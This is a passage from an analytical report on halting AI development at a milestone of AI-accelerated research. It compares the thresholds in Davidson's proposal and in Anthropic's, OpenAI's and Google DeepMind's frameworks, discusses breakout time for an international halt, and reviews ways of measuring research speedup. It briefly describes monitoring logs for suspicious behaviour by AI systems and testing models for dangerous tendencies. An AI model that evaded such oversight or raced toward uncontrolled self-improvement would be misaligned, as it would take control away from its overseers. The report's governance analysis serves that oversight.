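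Acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, which end when a part of the work that AI has not improved becomes the bottleneck, in line with Amdahl's law. They also think AI may improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, and more slowly at messier work. In that case, the milestone could come long before AI was capable of much harm outside those areas, and the lead time would be longer than the pace suggested.

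### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to the claim that progress may feed on itself is that computing power may limit it. As AI learns to do more research tasks, a company has to divide the same chips among more of them. GovAI's model of efficiency and capability implies that capability gains alone cannot sustain acceleration on fixed compute, and that AI must also need less compute to run. Experiments may require more compute too. Nobody yet knows whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but according to GovAI's review, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if they must.

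Supporters can reply that a halt could be necessary even if progress eventually slowed, because a temporary burst might be enough to bring AI to the dangerous level. In one of Eth and Davidson's scenarios, software at first doubles every three days. Although r is only 0.9, AI makes about five years' worth of progress in the first year, more than the three years' worth in the illustrative example. But that starting pace is extreme. If software instead began by doubling monthly and r were 0.7, the first year would bring roughly as much progress as AI already makes in a year, including gains from hardware. Compute limits could thus extend the lead time from months to years, which would give a reactive trigger a better chance of working.

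Another objection is that a single new model might take a company from a small speedup to a very large one, leaving no period in which to measure a doubling. Davidson considered this less likely than gradual acceleration, but proposed a second warning sign to cover it: AI completing a wide range of difficult research tasks on its own. A company can test for this before it gives a new model to all its researchers. Davidson suggested that if the results are unclear, the company could give the model to a small fraction of staff and measure how much faster they work.

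A model can't speed up research until the company uses it for research, and the company controls that step if it tests the model first and keeps it secure. But a model might do well on set tasks in a test and still add little to a real project, or do poorly because the testers failed to draw out its abilities. A capability test gives earlier warning than a measured speedup, though it is less direct evidence that research has accelerated.

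Harm may also come before the milestone. Adding a reactive trigger, which halts development once harm appears, would cover this case. But it weakens the conclusion that only a milestone trigger leaves time to act, because a reactive trigger may be the only one that works for dangers that appear early and visibly.

Participants in CSET's workshop had at least four views of how automation might develop. AI might make research ever more productive and set off an explosion. It might automate more and more of the work but produce too little to sustain further gains. Tasks that AI could not do might limit overall progress. Or progress might be fast but keep creating new kinds of work for people. The workshop's report concludes that new data on automation may not show which view is right, so it may be difficult to detect an explosion in advance or to rule one out.

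Each side can explain away evidence against its view. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic may see a lasting limit on its general intelligence, while someone who expects an explosion may blame poor software tools and predict that the weakness will soon disappear. When AI takes over more research tasks, the sceptic may reply that these were the easiest to specify and check. A twofold speedup would be compatible with all four pictures.

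This uncertainty is part of the case for a milestone trigger, because proof of an explosion may come too late. It is also a reason for caution, since some halts would interrupt progress that was about to level off. Supporters therefore need both a forecast and a view about which mistake would be worse. CSET's report still recommends collecting better data, partly to learn whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields. If it does not, large effects outside AI companies may lag behind automation inside them, which would give governments time to respond.

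METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggests that some test results could narrow the disagreement. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and published the results in August 2025. METR asked them for the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

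The participants also gave forecasts on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Strong results on day-long research tasks would have been much less informative, because many participants already expected them by 2027. The groups also disagreed about extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts gave each of four such events a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

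METR treats the pilot as suggestive, since the sample was small and unrepresentative and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The question also covered growth in hardware, so a threefold rise would not by itself have shown that AI was responsible, although both groups thought hardware growth was unlikely to accelerate much. The forecasts are now out of date, because the participants made them before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies.

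## Where existing proposals set the threshold

The timing argument supports an early milestone but doesn't establish how early it should be. Researchers and companies have proposed several thresholds. These differ in what they measure, how high they are and what happens when AI reaches them, and only some lead to a halt.

### Davidson's two warning signs

Davidson details his proposal in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). He regards AI as very dangerous once it could triple the pace of a company's software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. Suppose researchers used to halve the compute needed to train a given model every 12 months. At three times the pace, they would halve it every four months, so better training methods alone would multiply effective compute by eight rather than by two in a year. Davidson likens this to going from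 GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, but starting from an already extremely capable system. He thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three-quarters of research tasks to have this effect.

He sets the threshold for halting lower, at a doubled pace of progress, because the pace might rise well beyond a tripling soon after a company measured one. A company should pause when it observes either of two warning signs, unless it already has strong protections, such as security that can withstand a hostile state.

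One warning sign is that the company measures three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the example above, the compute needed for a given model would have fallen eightfold in 18 months. Davidson asks for three years' worth so that a lucky run of discoveries is less likely to cause a halt. If AI is very likely the reason, luck is less of a concern, and one year's worth in six months is enough. A company that sees the faster pace but can't explain it should pause at least temporarily while it investigates.

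The length of the window matters because an 18-month average includes slower months from before the pace doubled. The table shows the size of this effect by applying the illustrative example from the timing argument to software progress alone. For each test, it gives the actual pace when a company would first meet the test and the time since the pace passed twofold.

| How the pace rises | Three years' worth in 18 months | One year's worth in 6 months |
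|---|---|---|
| It doubles with every year's worth of progress | 6.6 times the old pace, 6 months late | 2.9 times, 2.7 months late |
| It doubles with every three years' worth | 2.9 times, 8 months late | 2.25 times, 2.9 months late |

If each advance greatly speeds up the next, the 18-month test detects a doubling only when the pace is already far beyond Davidson's danger level. The six-month test is barely fast enough, and a company that measures every two months, as he recommends, could detect the doubling up to two months later still. A company can use the shorter test only if it can show that AI is very likely the cause, so good evidence about the cause gives it more time to respond as well as preventing false alarms.

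Davidson's other warning sign, a test of whether a model can do research tasks on its own, covers sudden jumps. It must be very implausible that a model could fail the test and still triple the pace of software progress, but the test doesn't have to estimate the speedup. For instance, a company could argue that a model unable to do five of ten tasks alone might raise the pace of progress by half but could not greatly accelerate it. The first version could use quite basic tasks. As models came close to passing, the company would design a harder version that met the same standard. It would name one version the "trigger eval" and pause once a model passed it.

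If a model passes the test but seems unlikely to speed up research much, Davidson wants the company to pause anyway while a few employees try the model. If the company then decides to continue, it should review the decision every month for six months and choose a new test that would make it pause. This is a sensible way to correct a test that was too easy, but it also lets a company that does not want to stop keep replacing each test with a harder one, unless someone outside the company has to agree that the old one was too easy.

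### Anthropic's doubled pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. One is for its models to become able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than adding staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

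Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that doubled the rate would achieve something like an 81-fold scale-up in one year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the progress.

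Anthropic and Davidson both set a twofold threshold, but Anthropic's is higher because it counts progress from all sources, while his counts only software. Suppose compute and algorithms had each been improving threefold a year, for a ninefold overall gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If Anthropic's compute kept growing threefold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of progress at the old rate. Software progress would then be three times as fast as before, the level Davidson calls dangerous. At his threshold for a halt, algorithms would improve ninefold and the overall gain would be 27-fold, only 1.5 times the old pace. These figures are rough, and Anthropic's threshold refers to capabilities, not effective compute.

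The baseline raises Anthropic's threshold further. The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If a capability index normally rose 10 points a year but once rose 14 a year over three generations, the company would need to see or expect 28 points a year, not 20.

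In July Anthropic also specified that its threshold is not crossed if AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose good ideas become harder to find and progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI's help keeps it steady. This is a research speedup of two, because progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic's reason for not counting it is that the slowdown might keep cancelling AI's contribution, so that progress stays steady. Davidson's measured test would not be met either. This choice is defensible for the timing argument, because the lead time depends on how fast AI actually improves. But a company in this position already relies heavily on AI for its research, and the pace could jump if the slowdown ended.

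However, the words "observe or expect" can bring the threshold forward, since Anthropic does not have to wait for a doubling to appear in its data. The company has already used this provision. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, it determined that it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

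The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when this happens. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and wants its staff to become better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for defeating them. It publishes its findings in risk reports, which at least one outside expert must review.

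The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor its own most privileged employees could use its models to help cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard regardless of what others do. It commits to delaying development in two situations:

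- It has a model that crosses the threshold, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make the strong argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for safety. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

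Neither rule covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies were much closer to a milestone halt. In September 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable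 level.

In version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold and kept a single, higher one, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At the time, Anthropic defined this threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It also removed the language that implied a unilateral pause. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice, in April and July, and acknowledges that the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement has been difficult to define in a usable way.

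Anthropic dropped the commitment mainly because of competition. If it stopped to build protections while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It also dropped the commitment because the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since the admission would have required very expensive protections or even a pause. Karnofsky, who wrote the tripwire proposal, led the development of the new version.

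The old commitment always had exceptions. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also have to make the case for regulation to the US government. But this provision was in a footnote, and many readers understood the commitment as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

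The change worried them at first, because a promise to pause made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to proceed without adequate protections. An actual pause would also probably have shown governments more clearly than a report that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They later came to see the new version more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also liked that its risk reports cover models it uses only internally.

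Anthropic's argument about incentives applies to any milestone halt that depends on a company's own judgement. The stricter the consequence, the more a company gains by deciding that the evidence is not yet clear. One solution is to weaken the consequence. Another is to let outsiders decide whether AI has reached the milestone, which would preserve the halt but require giving them access to the company's internal data.

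In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He instead favours "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is introducing a small one. It will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter.

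This rule has no milestone, since it applies to each new frontier model however fast research is going. It would lengthen a six-month development cycle by at most 8%, but if cycles shrank to four weeks, it could add as much as half. A fixed wait therefore slows a fast takeoff more than ordinary progress, but it still lets the company continue indefinitely. Anthropic's position may soon change again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

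### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Either of two indicators is enough to reach the threshold. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms the best human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The framework also has a lower threshold, "High", which requires stronger security but no halt. It applies to a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

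Critics argue that both Critical indicators come too late. Once AI is found to do research better than any human, there may be little time left to act. The lagging indicator would be met even later. If "several months" means six, and progress jumps straight to five times its 2024 pace and stays there, AI makes two and a half years' worth of progress before the threshold is met, which the critics round to three. A gradual rise would add the progress made before the pace reached that level.

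The illustrative example shows why this could matter. In it, once the pace of progress has doubled, another three years' worth of progress makes AI too dangerous to stop. The pace reaches fivefold after about 1.3 years' worth. Even if it then stopped rising, the remaining 1.7 years' worth would take four months, and AI would become too dangerous to stop two months before OpenAI's threshold was met. If the danger were much further away, there would be enough time, so the criticism depends on how close one thinks the danger is.

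The critics also doubt that anyone could tell when the lagging indicator had been met. OpenAI doesn't specify how to decide that two improvements are equivalent, or how long "several months" is. The critics cite an estimate that the compute needed in pre-training halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range for the trend that researchers measure best. A lower threshold gives more warning, but it is harder to prove that AI has reached it, because a twofold acceleration might not stand out from this uncertainty as a fivefold one would.

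OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protections. It must first acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. The critics object that OpenAI would be judging itself. They point out that outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI has since said it will rewrite its safety rules following the Hugging Face attack, so these provisions may change.

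The critics instead suggest halting when an independent body finds that AI's "time horizon" exceeds two months. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A good researcher needs roughly two months to produce a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The critics admit that the figure is arbitrary, but the exact choice may not matter much. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every three and a half months, so lowering the threshold from two months to one would bring the halt forward by only about three and a half months. A model that can do such tasks would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

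Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one threshold for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the first when developers have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security at both thresholds and reviews the case for safety before large-scale use, including use inside the company. The word "substantially" leaves the company more discretion than a numerical threshold such as a factor of two or five would. The automation threshold at least specifies whose work the AI must be able to do.

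In 2025 a group of researchers from China and the West likewise proposed minimum safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, started a project on the governance of recursive self-improvement because there were no agreed signals for when it should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, the institute's research director for AI security, tries to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Such a line would depend on how people and AI systems share the work, which an inspector might be able to check without estimating the pace of progress.

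### Speed, tasks and staff

The table compares the main thresholds.

| Threshold | What counts | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, measured pace | Software progress | Three years' worth in 18 months, or one year's worth in six if AI is very likely the cause | Halt unless protections are in place |
| Davidson, evaluation | Research tasks that AI can do alone | For example, five out of ten | Halt unless protections are in place |
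| Anthropic, pace | Progress in overall capabilities | Two years' worth in one year, observed or expected | Safeguards and reports, with a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic, replacement | Ability to replace research staff | All research scientists and engineers | The same |
| OpenAI, Critical | Pace of generational improvement, or research ability | Five times the 2024 pace for several months, or better than the best scientists | Halt until safeguards are specified |
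| Google DeepMind | Pace of AI progress, or ability to replace staff | "Substantially" faster, or any team that improves AI | Stronger security and a safety review |

The speed of progress matters most to the timing argument because it determines how long people have to respond. It also takes the longest to measure, because progress has to happen before anyone can compare it with an earlier period, and then someone has to separate AI's contribution from that of chips and staff.

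The share of research tasks that AI has automated can give earlier notice, but it doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest as fast as before, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half the work could at most double the pace, and tripling it would require automating at least two-thirds. Davidson's estimate of more than three-quarters is higher, as one would expect when AI's work also takes time and experiments need compute. The share also depends on what one counts. For example, Claude's 80% share of Anthropic's new code would allow up to a fivefold speedup if AI research consisted only of writing code.

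A replacement threshold is easier to understand, and a company can test for it before it uses a new model widely. Its timing depends on which staff AI must replace. Anthropic's old entry-level threshold might have been met well before the pace of progress doubled, while its current one requires AI to replace every researcher and engineer. People could go on choosing research directions for years while AI made everything else much faster, and the current threshold would remain unmet. Zinner recounts that in November 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, one day before announcing that it expected the pace of progress to double.

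A rule that halts development only at full replacement would therefore probably take effect too late to satisfy the timing argument. Davidson's combination is more robust because a task test can detect a sudden jump, and measuring the pace of progress can detect a gradual rise that the tasks miss. However, halting at either sign increases the chance of stopping progress that would soon have levelled off.

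### Breakout time

A government could first decide how much time it needs to catch and stop a violation, then set the threshold at a level of AI ability that leaves that much time. A September 2026 proposal for an international halt takes this approach, using an idea from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb, so that other countries would have time to detect a violation and respond. In the AI proposal, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-resourced violator would need to get from the most advanced permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones, and detection and response together must take less time than that.

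A harmless system may therefore still be too advanced to allow. A model that is 80% of the way to a dangerous capability might do no damage itself, but a violator could use it to complete the last 20% before inspectors noticed.

The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. Its author wants to be confident of at least one year in practice, because many institutions hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The longer target allows for error, since estimates of AI progress are unreliable. If a three-year forecast turned out to be one year, governments could still respond, but the same error in a one-year forecast would leave them four months, which might be too short.

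In the illustrative example with strong feedback, a line at twice the old pace leaves only 7.6 months, even for a violator with the same resources as a leading company. A line at five times the old pace leaves about 2.4 months. To leave a full year, the line would have to be set at about 1.3 times the old pace, which would be very hard to tell from ordinary variation. To leave two years, the halt would have to start almost eight months before AI sped up research at all. Weaker feedback or a more distant danger would allow a higher line.

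Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting chips. If a violator could work only half as fast as a leading company, the line at twice the old pace would leave about 15 months instead of 7.6. The proposal would let a treaty trade off the two limits to some extent, permitting more capable models if it allowed each developer fewer chips. It would also let the authority in charge lower the line later. If someone leaked a method that made training much more efficient, the old line would no longer leave enough time, and the authority might order developers to destroy the weights of their most capable models.

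The author believes that AI companies are already one to two years from full recursive self-improvement, and would therefore start by destroying the weights of some existing models. This would have a limited effect, because nobody can recall every copy of the openly available models, which the author estimated were six to eight months behind the frontier. Going back to their level would extend the breakout time to between one and a half years and a little over two and a half, so a treaty might still need limits on chips to reach the target.

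Breakout time is most useful for an agreement among parties who don't trust one another. A company halting its own work needs enough time to notice the milestone and stop, but it can set a higher threshold because it doesn't need time to detect hidden violations. An international halt does need that time, so it requires a lower threshold or much tighter control of chips. Setting either threshold requires an estimate of how quickly AI would advance from the permitted level to a dangerous one, and forecasters disagree widely about that.

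## How research speedup is measured

A plan to halt AI development when research reaches a threshold, such as twice its old pace, can work only if someone can tell when that has happened. Researchers have tried to measure AI's effect on research through randomised trials, staff surveys, counts of code and the test scores of finished models. Their results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because the methods measure different things.

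### Four quantities

The simplest measure is how much time AI saves on a task. If a researcher needs one hour to write a program that used to take four, AI has made that task four times as fast.

Labour uplift covers everything a researcher does. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes coding four times as fast but helps with nothing else. The same work now takes 25 hours, so labour uplift is 1.6. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company with a labour uplift of four would be equally happy to give up AI if its staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including coding, thinking and meetings. That is worth more than having four times as many staff, because larger teams spend more time coordinating.

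Software progress speeds up less than labour uplift because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Overall capability progress speeds up even less because it also depends on growth in training compute. Anthropic's twofold threshold refers to overall capability, while Davidson's refers to software progress. Staff who report that AI has doubled their output are describing labour uplift at most, and often only the time saved on certain tasks.

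### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from a doubled pace of overall capability progress and works backwards to how much AI must be helping researchers for that to happen. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

The calculation assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better software must supply all the extra progress. If software used to supply half of a normal year's progress, it must now supply one and a half years' worth, or three times as much. If it used to supply two-thirds, it must now supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra widens this range to between two and three because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

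The next step converts software progress into labour. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, and assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise fourfold to double the pace of software progress and ninefold to triple it.

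Finally, Cotra assumes that good ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies added staff and compute at a fairly steady rate, enough to offset the growing difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce still grows at its old rate. AI's contribution must therefore keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary labour uplift may be about ten, though it could be substantially more or less.

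The estimated labour uplift depends heavily on the assumption about experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli's formula weights labour slightly more than compute, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. The table shows the labour uplift implied by each set of assumptions, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

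| Software speedup | Equal weights, compute on its old trend | Labour weighted 0.55, compute on its old trend | Compute rises in step with labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 times | 9 | 7.4 | 3 |

Very different labour uplifts could thus produce the same doubling of overall pace. Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate their own uplift at about twelvefold. These reports are weak evidence because people have judged AI's effect on their work badly in the past.

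With equal weights throughout, a labour uplift of two makes software progress 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. A company that halted when its staff had become twice as productive would therefore stop long before the pace of overall progress had doubled.

### Randomised trials

Randomised trials give the most direct evidence of how much time AI saves on a task, because chance decides when people may use it. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers overestimated AI's benefit by 40 percentage points. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

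METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The developers described each of more than 800 tasks in advance, and METR then chose at random whether they could use AI for it. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

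In February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that these figures were unreliable and probably too low. Some developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

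These problems get worse as AI becomes more useful. METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials, higher pay and a fixed set of tasks. It could also bar some developers from using AI altogether, but even fewer people might then agree to take part, and the results would be less precise. A frontier company would face the same difficulty and have more to lose, since some of its researchers would have to work without AI while the company raced its competitors. Even a perfect trial would show only how much time AI saved on the chosen tasks.

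### Staff surveys

Surveys are cheaper and can cover a researcher's whole job. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about both speed and value, because people with access to AI can end up doing work that is quick but unimportant. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that the project hardly needs.

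The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median gain in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on how METR phrased the question. In one version, respondents put the gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR's trial found a slowdown over a period that included March 2025, though the survey covered different people and asked about value.

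METR found reasons to think some answers were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

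Companies' own surveys have often been smaller. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of two Claude models, and later polled 130 on Slack about Mythos. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Redwood Research also considered a fourfold labour uplift very unlikely, despite Anthropic's survey result.

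METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and direct the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who can compare many people's work. That would probably help, but respondents must still imagine doing their current job without AI, and each year fewer of them have recently worked without it.

### Code, tasks and agent time

Companies can also count code, which doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

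METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies a labour uplift above two. Suppose that coding used to take half of researchers' time, and that code and other work contribute equally to research in a Cobb-Douglas model. If AI multiplies the amount of code by eight and everything else stays the same, labour uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

This result hardly depends on how well code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift time away from coding. They might spend a sixth of their time on it, and each hour would then have to produce about 23 times as much code as before to explain the eightfold increase in total code. If code is a good substitute, they might spend five-sixths of their time coding, and each hour would need to produce only about five times as much. Labour uplift is between 2.7 and 2.9 in both cases.

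The result depends much more on what the extra code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. One of Kwa's colleagues suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. If so, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 2.7-fold, and labour uplift to 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and other METR researchers disagree with his conclusion.

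Even taken at face value, an eightfold increase in code implies much less than a doubling of the pace of progress. Under Tadepalli's weights, if experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. If software supplies half of overall progress, overall progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

Another method is to estimate how much of the work AI leads. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has devised an automation scale for this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course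 and approves the result.

These shares show how widely the company uses AI in its research, but they are hard to convert into a speedup. By Amdahl's law, automating 26% of the work would speed up research by a factor of at most 1.35, but AI also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger. The share could also rise because AI takes on extra tasks of little value, and it might barely change when AI takes over a bottleneck, even though research could then accelerate sharply.

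OpenAI instead compares the time that agents and people spend working. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent activity as a day. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

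This ratio measures effort, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or less than an hour of a researcher's. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also found that researchers were running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown considerably, so AI may not have been the main reason. The figures are most useful for tracking change within one company. OpenAI does not expect research to speed up as quickly as the figures rise.

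### The slope of a capability index

All these methods use data on researchers' work to infer its effect on progress. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores the finished models instead, and the slope of those scores over time measures how fast overall capability is improving. METR relied partly on Anthropic's internal version of that index to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

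Whether scores are rising twice as fast depends on the baseline chosen. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later. Anthropic had therefore doubled its own pace without the industry's pace doubling a second time.

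A trend combined across companies can also accelerate when no single company's trend does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased. An index of the best model from any company can accelerate for the same reason. A trigger rule therefore has to specify which companies' past records to use, as well as which years.

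It must also require enough models to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump, such as one from training a much larger model. Suppose an index rose 10 points a year until the pace doubled to 20. The company completes a model every two months, and scores typically stray two points from the trend. If analysts could rule out a jump, three models would be enough to detect the doubling. If they allow for one, the slope estimated from three models has a margin of error of about 17 points a year either way, which is too wide. Five models bring the margin below 8 points, which is narrow enough, but the fifth is completed eight months after the first.

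In the timing argument's illustrative example, strong feedback left only 7.6 months between the doubling and AI too dangerous to stop. A pace that kept rising would be easier to spot than the steady doubling assumed here, but analysts might still spend much of that time arguing about whether the pace had jumped.

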